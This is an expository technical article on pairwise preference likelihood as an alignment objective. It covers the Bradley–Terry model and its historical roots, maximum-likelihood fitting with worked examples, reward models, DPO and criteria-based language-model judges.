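# Pairwise preference likelihood as an alignment objective: fitting a judge and its criteria to observed choices

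## The objective and its parts

Pairwise preference likelihood is the probability a judge gives to choices that people, or other models, have already made between two outputs. Developers of language models collect many such choices and use them for alignment, which means making a model behave as people want. The objective is to set the judge's adjustable parts to make this probability as high as possible. For a long time those parts were always numbers, but in recent work they are sometimes written criteria that a language model reads before it compares the two outputs.

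Suppose an annotator compares two answers to the prompt "How long should I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk?" The short answer gives six minutes and recommends cold water afterwards. The other runs to four paragraphs on the chemistry of eggs and never gives a time. The annotator picks the short answer. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice form one preference pair. A judge, which here means anything that assigns a preference between two outputs, is then given the prompt and the answers without the annotator's choice. If the judge puts probability 0.8 on the short answer, the pair contributes log 0.8 = −0.223 to the objective (all logarithms here are natural). The contribution would be −0.010 at probability 0.99, −0.693 at 0.5, and −1.609 at 0.2, where the judge favors the answer the annotator rejected. The maximum contribution is zero, and there is no lower bound.

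For the general form, write x for a prompt, y⁺ for the preferred output, y⁻ for the rejected one, and Φ for whatever in the judge is open to adjustment. With N preference pairs, the objective is:

maximise over Φ:  Σᵢ log P_Φ(yᵢ⁺ ≻ yᵢ⁻ ∣ xᵢ),  for i = 1, …, N

The symbol ≻ means "beats", and the bar means "given". The formula doesn't specify how the judge computes P. *PILAF* (2025), a paper on sampling preference data, writes the objective for any parameterised distribution over two-way choices, with an optional weight on each prompt. It treats the Bradley–Terry model, described in the next section, as a special case. Many papers instead minimise the negative of the average, which they call a loss, and this gives the same best Φ.

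### Likelihood, and why the logarithms

The likelihood of a set of parameters is the probability that the judge, with those parameters, assigns to the observed data. For the single pair in the example, it is 0.8. For many pairs, it is the product of the separate probabilities, as with a run of coin tosses. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is useful partly because the product can be too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to hold. If a judge puts 0.8 on the preferred output in each of 10,000 pairs, the likelihood is about 10 to the power −969, while the sum of the natural logarithms is about −2,231.

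The logarithm also affects which judge scores best. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that maximising the average probability is a different problem from maximising the average log-probability. Suppose one judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to the preferred output in each of two pairs, and another assigns 0.99 and 0.25. The second judge has the higher average probability (0.62 against 0.60) but the lower log-likelihood (−1.40 against −1.02), because going from 0.6 to 0.25 lowers the logarithm more than going from 0.6 to 0.99 raises it.

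Multiplying probabilities assumes that the choices are independent once the prompts and outputs are fixed. Real datasets do not fully satisfy this assumption. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs that share a prompt. The developers averaged over the pairs from each prompt so that a prompt with many responses would not dominate the sum.

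### What can go in the parameter slot

The simplest choice for Φ is one number per item, its score. The judge's probability then depends on the gap between two scores, and a function called the sigmoid does the conversion:

σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid takes any number and returns one between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives 0.5, a gap of 1.386 gives the 0.8 of the egg example, and a gap of −1.386 gives 0.2. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) applies the sigmoid to comparisons between language models. Model i has a score sᵢ, judge k has a positive multiplier γₖ, and the probability that judge k picks model i over model j is σ(γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)). If the gap between two scores is 0.693, a judge with multiplier 2 picks the higher-scoring model with probability 0.8, and a judge with multiplier 1 picks it with probability 0.67. The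 method fits the scores and multipliers together, using only the judges' choices.

A list of scores gives no probability for items outside the list, so it can't be used for new responses to new prompts. A reward model avoids this limitation because it is a neural network that outputs a score for any prompt and response. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small linear layer that maps the network's final internal state to a single number. Φ is then the network's weights, often billions of them.

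The remaining option is to leave the network alone and change what it reads. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, the paper behind a method known as Auto-Rubric, present this as a choice about the form of Φ and write the two versions in parallel:

| | Network weights | Criteria set |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Φ = θ, a list of d real numbers | Φ = R, a set drawn from the space V of all possible criteria |
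| Preference | P_θ(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ ∣ x) = σ(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻)) | P_R(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ ∣ x) = LLM_judge(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ ∣ x, y⁺, y⁻, R) |
| Objective | maximise over θ: Σᵢ log P_θ(yᵢ⁺ ≻ yᵢ⁻ ∣ xᵢ) | maximise over R: Σᵢ log P_R(yᵢ⁺ ≻ yᵢ⁻ ∣ xᵢ) |

Here r_θ is the reward model's score and LLM_judge is a language model with R in its prompt. The bottom row differs between the columns by only one letter, but the middle row differs considerably. In the left column, θ contains everything the judge has learned about quality. In the right column, the language model would have its own preferences even if R were empty. The fit therefore depends on both R and the model prompted with it, although the notation P_R shows only R. Another model with the same criteria will generally give different probabilities.

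In the egg example, suppose the 0.8 came from a judge whose one criterion was "prefer the answer that gives the user what they asked for". If the criterion were instead "prefer the more detailed answer", the probability of the short answer might drop to 0.3. The pair's contribution would then fall from −0.223 to −1.204 without any change to the network. Criteria in use range from a single instruction to something closer to a marking scheme. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) gives "Select the more polite output" as an example of a single instruction. Xie and colleagues group their criteria under five headings, each with several concrete checks, such as verifying names, numbers and dates.

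Papers use "rubric", "principle" or "constitution" for what this report calls a criterion or a criteria set. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria, but other authors also use the word for a single item in the set. For Findeis and colleagues, a constitution is a short list of principles, each an instruction to the judge. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) propose separate meanings for the terms. A constitution applies to every prompt, a rubric is specific to one prompt or domain, and a principle is a single dimension of quality. They add that constitutions and rubrics are the same mathematical object, conditioned more or less tightly on the input. The distinction that matters for the objective is whether one criteria set has to serve all the pairs or each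 prompt gets its own.

### Probabilities and verdicts

A language model that compares two answers usually returns a verdict, which is a choice with no probability attached. In *PReMISE* (2026), the judge is given a numbered list of criteria and both responses, and must reply with only the letter A or B. With a widely used prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the judge writes a short explanation and then a letter, with a third letter for ties.

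A probability can be converted to a verdict by thresholding it at 0.5, but the verdict doesn't preserve the probability. Two judges that assign 0.51 and 0.99 to the chosen output return the same verdict, though they contribute −0.673 and −0.010 to the log-likelihood. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both verdicts and probabilities for the narrower question of whether one response meets one criterion. One version of the judge writes "Yes" or "No". The other stops just before the answer, subtracts the log-probability of "No" from that of "Yes", and applies the sigmoid to the difference to get a probability.

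The objective doesn't work with bare verdicts. A verdict amounts to a probability of 1 or 0, and log 0 is minus infinity, so one mismatch in ten thousand pairs would give a criteria set a score of minus infinity. Any two sets with at least one mismatch each would tie. Xie and colleagues use a judge that returns verdicts, so they treat the right-hand column of the table as an ideal and count matching verdicts instead. The share of pairs that match is the judge's reconstruction accuracy.

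The annotator's choice is also a verdict, recorded as a 1 or a 0. It is a single draw from the true preference probability, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) define in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one output to the other. If four people in five prefer the short answer about eggs, one annotator in five will record the opposite. Over many such pairs, a judge that gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.8 has an average log-likelihood of −0.500 per pair, and a judge that gives it 0.99 averages −0.929. Counting correct verdicts would miss this difference, because both judges are right equally often.

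### Three uses that are easy to confuse

The expression P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ ∣ x) turns up in three different jobs, and what separates them is which part is free to move.

Fitting a judge to recorded preferences means keeping the pairs fixed and adjusting the judge's weights so that the preferred outputs receive more probability. Reward-model training is the standard example.

Choosing criteria for a fixed judge changes only the text of the criteria, while the pairs and the judge's weights stay the same. Findeis and colleagues define the task as finding the constitution of at most n principles under which a given language model's verdicts agree most often with the original annotations. They wanted to explain a dataset, by showing which rules would reproduce its annotations, as much as to build a judge for later use.

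Training a policy, the language model that writes the outputs, to win the judge's comparisons updates the policy instead of the judge and criteria, which stay fixed. The policy writes new outputs during training, so no annotator has chosen between them. In the egg example, the policy would write two new answers, the judge would compare them, and training would make answers like the winner more probable. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a general objective for this training. It takes a non-decreasing function of the probability that an output beats a comparison output, averages it over the policy's own outputs, and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy. If the function leaves the probability unchanged, the average is the policy's win rate.

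*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) explains why learning a policy from preferences differs from ordinary maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood ordinarily starts from samples of the thing to imitate, but preference data has no samples from the ideal policy, only pairs of competing outputs, each labeled with which one did better. One can fit a judge to those labels by maximum likelihood, but finding a policy that does well under the judge is a further problem, which a high likelihood in the fit does not by itself solve.

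The three jobs are easy to confuse because a single paper may contain all of them. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which extends the criteria approach to image generation, first gives the loss for a conventional reward model. It then defines the search for criteria that make a judge agree with recorded preferences. Finally, it trains an image generator on the frozen judge's verdicts, with a fixed reward for the winning image and a fixed penalty for the losing one. The paper uses θ for the judge's parameters in one formula and the generator's in another.

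*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) separates the roles more clearly in its notation. A criteria generator writes criteria r for each question q, a small frozen judge J scores an answer a against them, and the preference probability is σ(J(q, r, a⁺) − J(q, r, a⁻)). Training alternates between updating the criteria generator to widen the score gap between better and worse answers and updating the policy to produce answers that score higher. The preference pairs come from the policy itself. One of the three ways of building them treats a later answer as preferred to an earlier one, on the assumption that training has improved the policy, so the likelihood then measures agreement with that assumption rather than with anyone's choice. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the gap never exceeds 1 and the probability never exceeds about 0.73.

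Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits a judge and trains a policy at the same time. Like reward-model training, it maximises the preference likelihood over recorded pairs, but an output's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. Here Φ is the policy's weights, so raising the likelihood directly changes what the model tends to write, without a separate judge.

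## The Bradley–Terry model and its maximum-likelihood fit

The simplest judge gives each item one score and applies the sigmoid to the difference between two items' scores to get the probability that the first is preferred. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper, though its main ideas date from the late 1920s. Reward models and DPO use the same formula and change only how the scores are computed.

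### From handwriting and chess to a general model

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. Thurstone started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens several times will sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other. He therefore supposed that each specimen produces an impression that varies around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at the time. The farther apart the two typical values are, the more consistently the observer picks the same specimen, so the proportion of times each specimen is chosen measures the distance between the values.

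The impressions in Thurstone's model follow a normal distribution. Thurstone regarded this as part of the definition of the scale for a single observer, but for a group of judges it is an assumption that can be false. He thought it safe unless the group is "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". This caveat also applies to preference datasets for language models, which usually pool many annotators.

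In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, all impressions vary equally and independently. The distance between two specimens is then √2 · z(p), where p is the proportion of judgments in favor of the better one and z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. The √2 appears because the difference between two such impressions has √2 times the standard deviation of either one. If judges prefer one specimen to the other in 3 of 4 comparisons, z is 0.674 and the distance is 0.954.

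Ernst Zermelo (1929, translated 2001) studied how to rank chess players in *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*. In the usual tournament, every player meets every other the same number of times, and the organisers rank players by games won. Win totals are less informative when the schedule is uneven, because a player may have met only weak opponents. Zermelo gave each player i a positive playing strength vᵢ, let i beat j with probability vᵢ/(vᵢ + vⱼ), and looked for the strengths that make the actual results most probable. In a full round robin, this gives the same order as counting wins, but it also works when some players have never met.

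According to David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, statisticians overlooked Zermelo's paper until the mid-1960s. By then Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had independently developed the same model to compare experimental treatments. In a passage reproduced in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, they advised readers to compare the logarithms of the strengths, which lie on a linear scale. Those logarithms are the scores of the previous section, sᵢ = log vᵢ.

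In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce justified the Bradley–Terry model without referring to impressions. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about twenty justifications, including one from maximum entropy and another from sudden-death play-offs.

### Two derivations of the sigmoid

Luce's choice axiom concerns choices from menus of any size. Let P_T(i) be the probability that someone picks item i from the full menu T, and P_S(i) the probability of picking it from a smaller menu S. The axiom is:

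P_S(i) = P_T(i) / Σₖ P_T(k),  summing over the items k in S

Removing options raises the probabilities of the remaining ones by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. If people choose among three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third is removed, they should choose the first two with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375.

To get the model, set vᵢ = P_T(i) and let S contain only i and j. The axiom becomes Zermelo's formula. Dividing top and bottom by vᵢ then gives the sigmoid:

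P(i ≻ j) = vᵢ / (vᵢ + vⱼ) = 1 / (1 + vⱼ/vᵢ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The axiom is strong. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions a standard objection, in which a traveler is indifferent between a car and a red bus and takes each half the time. If a blue bus is added that differs from the red one only in its paint, the axiom implies that the car's share drops to a third, because the ratio of car to red bus must stay at one to one. A real traveler would presumably still drive half the time. Near-duplicate answers to a prompt could cause the same problem when the choice is among three or more answers.

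The other derivation keeps Thurstone's varying impressions and changes the shape of the noise. Suppose the impression of item i is its score plus a random term from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)). The impression of item i then has:

probability of falling below t:  exp(−vᵢ e^(−t))
density at t:  vᵢ e^(−t) exp(−vᵢ e^(−t))

Item i wins if its impression lands at some t and the impression of j falls below t. So multiply the density for i by the probability for j, and integrate over t:

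P(i ≻ j) = ∫ vᵢ e^(−t) exp(−(vᵢ + vⱼ) e^(−t)) dt

The integrand is vᵢ/(vᵢ + vⱼ) times the density of an item with strength vᵢ + vⱼ, and that density integrates to 1. The integral is therefore vᵢ/(vᵢ + vⱼ), which is σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) again.

Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument for why noise would have this shape. It treats an impression as a combination of many small stimuli. If people respond to the average of the stimuli, the impression is approximately normally distributed, which gives Thurstone's model. If they respond to the strongest stimulus, the impression follows a Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of stimulus, which gives Bradley–Terry. I don't expect anyone to settle which of these describes an annotator comparing two answers, but it rarely matters because the two models usually give very similar fits.

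### The log-likelihood and its gradient

Let wᵢⱼ be the number of times i beat j, and nᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ the number of times they met. With the scores in the parameter slot, the preference likelihood is:

ℓ(s) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t). Writing pᵢⱼ for σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), each win of i over j therefore contributes 1 − pᵢⱼ to the derivative for sᵢ, and each loss contributes −pᵢⱼ. A win that the scores already made likely contributes little, while an upset contributes nearly 1. Adding these up over all opponents:

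∂ℓ/∂sᵢ = Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ) − wⱼᵢ pᵢⱼ] = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ − Σⱼ nᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ

The first sum on the right is the number of comparisons that i won, and the second is the number of wins expected from the current scores. If an item has won more than expected, its score should rise, and at the maximum the two numbers are equal for every item. Fang and colleagues point out that the Elo rating system used in chess takes a step along this gradient after each game, raising the winner's rating in proportion to how unexpected the win was.

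It also follows that, for a given schedule of comparisons, the fitted scores depend only on each item's total wins. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three results leaves every total unchanged, and therefore the fitted scores too.

### A three-item example

Suppose annotators compare three outputs with these results:

| Comparison | Result | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 3 of 4 | 3 |
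| B against C | B wins 3 of 4 | 3 |
| A against C | A wins 9 of 10 | 9 |

In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that i beats j are vᵢ/vⱼ, the ratio of their strengths. The odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C. Here the first two odds are both 3 and the third is 9, so the data satisfy this rule exactly. Strengths of 9, 3 and 1 reproduce all three rows. The scores are the logs of these strengths: log 9 = 2.197, log 3 = 1.099 and log 1 = 0.

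The gradient is zero at the fitted scores, which confirms the fit, because each item's expected wins equal its actual wins. A won 12 comparisons, B won 4 and C won 2. The fitted scores give the same expected totals: 4 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.9 = 12 for A, 4 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.75 = 4 for B, and 4 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.1 = 2 for C. If all three scores were equal, the expected totals would be 7, 4 and 7, and the gradient would be +5 for A, 0 for B and −5 for C.

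Equal scores give a log-likelihood of −12.48, and the fitted scores raise it to −7.75. The fitted probabilities equal the observed frequencies in all three match-ups, so no judge that assigns one probability to each match-up could do better on these data. The log-likelihood remains below zero because the annotators disagreed.

Thurstone's Case V gives nearly the same answer. On the z scale, B is 0.674 above C and A is 0.674 above B, so A is 1.349 above C. The probability that A is preferred to C is therefore 0.911, compared with 0.900 under Bradley–Terry. Distinguishing these two probabilities would take thousands of comparisons of A with C.

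The numbers in the table were chosen so that some set of scores matches all three rows. This isn't always possible, because two score gaps determine all three frequencies. If A had beaten C in 8 of 10 comparisons, for example, no scores would match every row. The next section covers such cases.

### Why there is a single peak

The second derivative of log σ(t) is −σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), which is negative for every t. Now move all the scores along a straight line, changing each sᵢ at a constant rate dᵢ. The second derivative of the log-likelihood along that line is:

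−Σ nᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)(dᵢ − dⱼ)²,  summing once over each pair of items

This can't be positive, so the log-likelihood is concave in the scores, and a method that keeps climbing cannot get stuck on a lower peak. The log-likelihood need not be concave in the strengths, because −log(vᵢ + vⱼ) curves upwards, so Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, switches to logarithms before proving concavity.

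The expression is zero only if dᵢ = dⱼ for every pair of compared items. If a chain of comparisons links all the items, dᵢ must then be the same for every item, so all the scores shift by the same amount. Such a shift changes no gap between scores and therefore no probability, so the data determine the scores only up to an added constant. In the example, (2.197, 1.099, 0) and (1.099, 0, −1.099) are the same fit, and a score of 2.197 is meaningful only relative to the chosen zero. The usual conventions set one item's score to zero or make the scores sum to zero, and the likelihood then has at most one maximum. If the items fall into two groups with no comparisons between them, each group's scores can shift separately, and the data give no basis for ranking an item in one group against an item in the other.

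### An item that never loses

The likelihood may have no maximum. If the example also includes an output D, and annotators prefer it to C in all five comparisons, these comparisons contribute 5 log σ(s_D) to the log-likelihood, with C's score at zero. This contribution is −0.63 at a score of 2, −0.034 at 5 and −0.0002 at 10, and it keeps rising towards zero without reaching it. The derivative is always positive because D's expected number of wins is below five at any finite score, so gradient ascent increases the score without bound.

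The same thing can happen with a group of items that won every comparison against items outside it. Hunter explains that doubling the strength of every item in the group then raises the likelihood. This can be repeated forever, so no finite strengths maximize it. Lester Ford gave the exact condition in 1957. A unique, finite maximum exists if and only if, however the items are divided into two non-empty groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must connect each item to every other. Zermelo had already dealt with cases where this condition fails. Glickman (2013), in *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)*, describes the first half of Zermelo's chess paper as a decomposition of tournaments into separate collections of players, and the second half as a numerical method.

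Violations are common in real data. When Hunter fitted an extension of the model, designed for rankings of many competitors, to the 2002 NASCAR season, 4 of the 87 drivers had to be removed first because they had finished last in every race they entered. Another remedy is to penalise large scores or put a prior distribution on all scores, which keeps the estimates finite whatever the results. Fang and colleagues note that one such prior amounts to adding fictitious comparisons to the dataset. A few invented losses for D would give it a high but finite score, which would depend mostly on the number of losses added.

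### Computing the scores

Setting the gradient to zero gives one equation per item, with no general closed-form solution. Zermelo's method rearranges each equation to put one strength on the left, and then applies the result repeatedly:

vᵢ ← Wᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (vᵢ + vⱼ)],  where Wᵢ is the total number of wins for i

Starting the three-item example at strengths of 1, 1 and 1, the first round gives A a strength of 12/(4/2 + 10/2) = 1.71. B stays at 1 and C falls to 0.29. Rescaled so that C has strength 1, successive rounds of simultaneous updates give:

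| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 3.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.52 | 3.54 | 1 |
| 3 | 8.03 | 3.31 | 1 |
| 4 | 8.37 | 3.18 | 1 |
| Limit | 9 | 3 | 1 |

Hunter shows why Zermelo's update always raises the log-likelihood. Each term −log(vᵢ + vⱼ) in the log-likelihood depends on two strengths. The graph of −log never falls below its tangent lines, so replacing each such term with its tangent at the current strengths gives a simpler function that equals the log-likelihood there and never exceeds it elsewhere. Each strength now appears in its own terms, and maximising over each separately gives Zermelo's update. Since the simpler function is a lower bound that equals the log-likelihood at the current strengths, raising it raises the log-likelihood by at least as much. Under Ford's condition, the method converges to the unique maximum from any positive starting point.

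The climb can be slow. In *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022), Newman rearranges the same equations differently:

vᵢ ← Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ vⱼ / (vᵢ + vⱼ)] / Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ / (vᵢ + vⱼ)]

Newman's version has the same solution as Zermelo's method and in some cases reaches it over a hundred times faster. On the three-item example, two passes that update one item at a time give 9.13, 2.95 and 1, which is closer to the solution than four rounds of Zermelo's method. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) prove in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that Newman's version converges if it updates the strengths one at a time, but can fail to converge if it updates them all at once. For very large datasets, people generally use stochastic gradient methods, which update on a few comparisons at a time.

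### Scores from a neural network

All of this assumes that the same items are compared repeatedly. Leaderboards of language models fit that assumption well. For Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, Fang and colleagues list 136,000 comparisons among 53 models. Preference data for training do not fit it. The same survey lists 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses for HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless behavior, so each response appears in a single comparison. If every response had its own free score, each winner would be undefeated and each pair would be disconnected from all the others. The score gap within every pair would then run to infinity, giving a perfect fit to the data but useless scores.

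Developers avoid this by computing the scores from a shared function of the prompt and the response. Christiano and colleagues did so in 2017, fitting a neural network to people's choices between short clips of an agent's behavior, and later work applied the method to text. The loss is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with its sign changed:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log σ(r_θ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r_θ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻))

The pairs are no longer isolated, because changing a weight to fit one pair changes the scores of all the others. A chain of comparisons between prompts is no longer necessary, but the model's predictions for a new prompt now depend on both the data and how the network generalises.

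The loss for a pair still pulls the two scores apart with weight 1 − p, where p is the probability of the preferred response, so the pairs that the model gets badly wrong have the most influence. Expected wins are no longer guaranteed to match observed wins for each item, since a network can't adjust one response's score in isolation. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) remark in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the scores are still determined only up to a constant. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, one can even add a different constant for every prompt without changing the loss. A reward of 3 on a question about eggs and a reward of 1 on a question about tax law therefore don't show that the egg answer is better.

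The log-likelihood is concave in the weights if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, because the gap between two scores is then linear in the weights. This is the case when developers freeze the network and train only its final layer. Concavity can fail with as few as two trained layers. Let the gap for a single pair be a·b, where a and b are weights in successive layers. The log-likelihood is log σ(1) ≈ −0.313 at both a = b = 1 and a = b = −1, but it falls to −0.693 at their midpoint, a = b = 0. A concave function can't be lower at the midpoint than at both endpoints. Training a full reward model is therefore not guaranteed to find the best weights, and two runs on the same data can end with different weights.

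A network that ranks every training pair correctly has the same problem as an undefeated item. Doubling the weights of its final layer doubles every gap and raises the likelihood, so no finite weights maximise it. For example, doubling a gap from 2 to 4 raises the probability of the observed choice from 0.88 to 0.98. The size of the fitted gaps therefore depends more on when training stopped, or how strongly the developers penalised large scores, than on how sure the annotators were.

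### Scores from the policy itself

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the reward network with an expression in the policy's own probabilities. The expression comes from the usual way of training a policy against a reward model, which maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β is a positive constant.) For a given reward r, that problem has a known solution:

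π*(y ∣ x) = π_ref(y ∣ x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference policy and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y ∣ x) / π_ref(y ∣ x)] + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the trainable policy π_θ in place of π* leaves the log-ratio score from the previous section, which goes into the Bradley–Terry loss as before:

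r_θ(x, y) = β log [π_θ(y ∣ x) / π_ref(y ∣ x)]

In the egg example, suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the short answer and halved that of the long one. The scores are log 2 and −log 2, so the gap is 1.386, and under the judge inside the policy the short answer is preferred with probability 0.8. If β is 0.1, the same 0.8 requires the ratio of the two factors by which training changed the probabilities to be 4¹⁰, about a million, instead of 4. Small changes per word can produce a ratio this large, because the probability of a long answer is a product over hundreds of words.

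Pukdee and colleagues describe a case where a score of this kind arises naturally. If the preferred response comes from a "good" source and the rejected one comes independently from a "bad" source, the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good source to its probability under the bad one, which they note resembles DPO's score. Developers who build pairs by sampling from a strong model and a weak one are close to this case.

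After the substitution, each pair still has the weight 1 − p, now multiplied by β, and the log-likelihood is again not concave in the model's weights. The free constant for each prompt disappears because a policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so the same constant can't be added to every response's score. This constraint doesn't determine whether an individual response's probability rises or falls. If the short answer's probability halves while the long answer's falls to an eighth, the gap is still log 4 and the likelihood is the same as before, but the policy has become less likely to write the answer the annotator preferred.

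The likelihood may still have no maximum at finite scores, but the scores are now unbounded only from below. A probability can't exceed 1, so the score of a preferred response is at most −β log π_ref(y⁺ ∣ x). The score of a rejected response has no lower bound, so if nothing in the data contradicts a preference, the likelihood can keep rising as the policy's probability of the rejected response approaches zero.

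## What the likelihood recovers when preferences do not follow the model

The Bradley–Terry model fit the previous section's three-output example exactly, but it would not have if A had beaten C in 8 of 10 comparisons instead of 9. Developers fit the model in both cases, usually without knowing which applies. When the model is wrong, the fit still recovers the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real preferences, with more weight on pairs that the dataset compares often.

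### The condition for an exact fit

Pukdee and colleagues start from the data and not from scores. They treat a dataset as draws from a distribution P over triplets, each made up of a prompt, a preferred output and a rejected one. Two outputs y and y′ can appear in either order, with probability P(x, y, y′) when y wins and P(x, y′, y) when it loses. The conditional preference distribution is the share of these comparisons that y wins:

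ω(y ≻ y′ ∣ x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)]

This quantity exists whatever process produced the choices. The Bradley–Terry model can represent it if some score function r makes ω(y ≻ y′ ∣ x) equal to σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) for every pair in the data. Since σ(t)/σ(−t) = e^t, this happens exactly when a positive function h satisfies:

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

The score is then log h. Around a loop of three outputs the values of h cancel, which gives the odds rule of the previous section that the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must multiply to 1. If A beats C 8 times in 10, the product is 3 × 3 × 1/4 = 2.25, which breaks the rule. The majority preferences are still consistent (A beats B, B beats C, A beats C), but the model also requires the log odds of A over C to equal the sum of the log odds of A over B and B over C. A dataset with only two answers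 per prompt contains no loops, so it can't reveal a violation.

The condition is guaranteed to hold when the preferred and rejected outputs are drawn independently from a good and a bad source, as in the previous section. Pukdee and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Whenever Bradley–Terry fits the preferences exactly, some pair of independent sources would generate the same preferences, though the real data may not have come from such sources. Dependence between the two outputs is therefore a warning sign but doesn't prove that the model is wrong. Their example of dependence is a preferred answer that someone wrote by editing the rejected one.

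### The fit as a projection

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the cost of stating the wrong probability. If y wins with probability p and the judge states q, it is:

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In the first section's example, where four people in five agree, stating 0.99 instead of 0.8 raised the average loss from 0.500 to 0.929. The difference, 0.429, is KL(0.8 ‖ 0.99). The divergence is zero only when q equals p.

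To see what the Bradley–Terry loss does, group the comparisons by pair. A pair with preference ω and fitted probability q contributes an average loss of −ω log q − (1 − ω) log(1 − q). This equals the loss of a judge that states ω exactly, plus KL(ω ‖ q). Averaging over pairs gives the theorem of Pukdee and colleagues:

average loss = constant + average of KL(ω ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

The constant comes from disagreement in the data, which no judge can remove, so minimising the loss means minimising the average divergence. This is a projection onto the Bradley–Terry family. If the ratio condition holds and the network can express the right scores, the divergence reaches zero and the fit recovers the true preference for every pair in the data.

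In the 8-of-10 example, the divergence can't reach zero. The best-fitting scores give A over B and B over C a probability of 0.685 each, compared with an observed 0.75, and A over C a probability of 0.826, compared with 0.80. The average divergence is only 0.006 per comparison, so the wrong model does little harm in this example.

### A cycle

The harm is greater if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. The odds around the loop multiply to 8. If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, each output wins two thirds of its comparisons with one opponent and one third with the other, so all three have the same number of wins. Fitted scores depend only on win totals, so the scores are equal and every fitted probability is 1/2. The loss is log 2 = 0.693 per comparison, whereas a judge that assigned the true probability of 2/3 would have a loss of 0.637. The gap,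 0.057 when computed from the unrounded losses, is the projection error, KL(2/3 ‖ 1/2). Someone who saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that people are indifferent, when there is a clear preference in every pair.

The fit also depends on which comparisons the developers collect. Suppose they compare A with B ten times as often as they compare either with C, and people's preferences stay the same. The scores now rank A first, C second and B last. They give A a 0.57 probability of beating C, although people prefer C to A two times in three. This can't happen when the model is correct and data are plentiful, because the same scores then fit every pair however often it appears.

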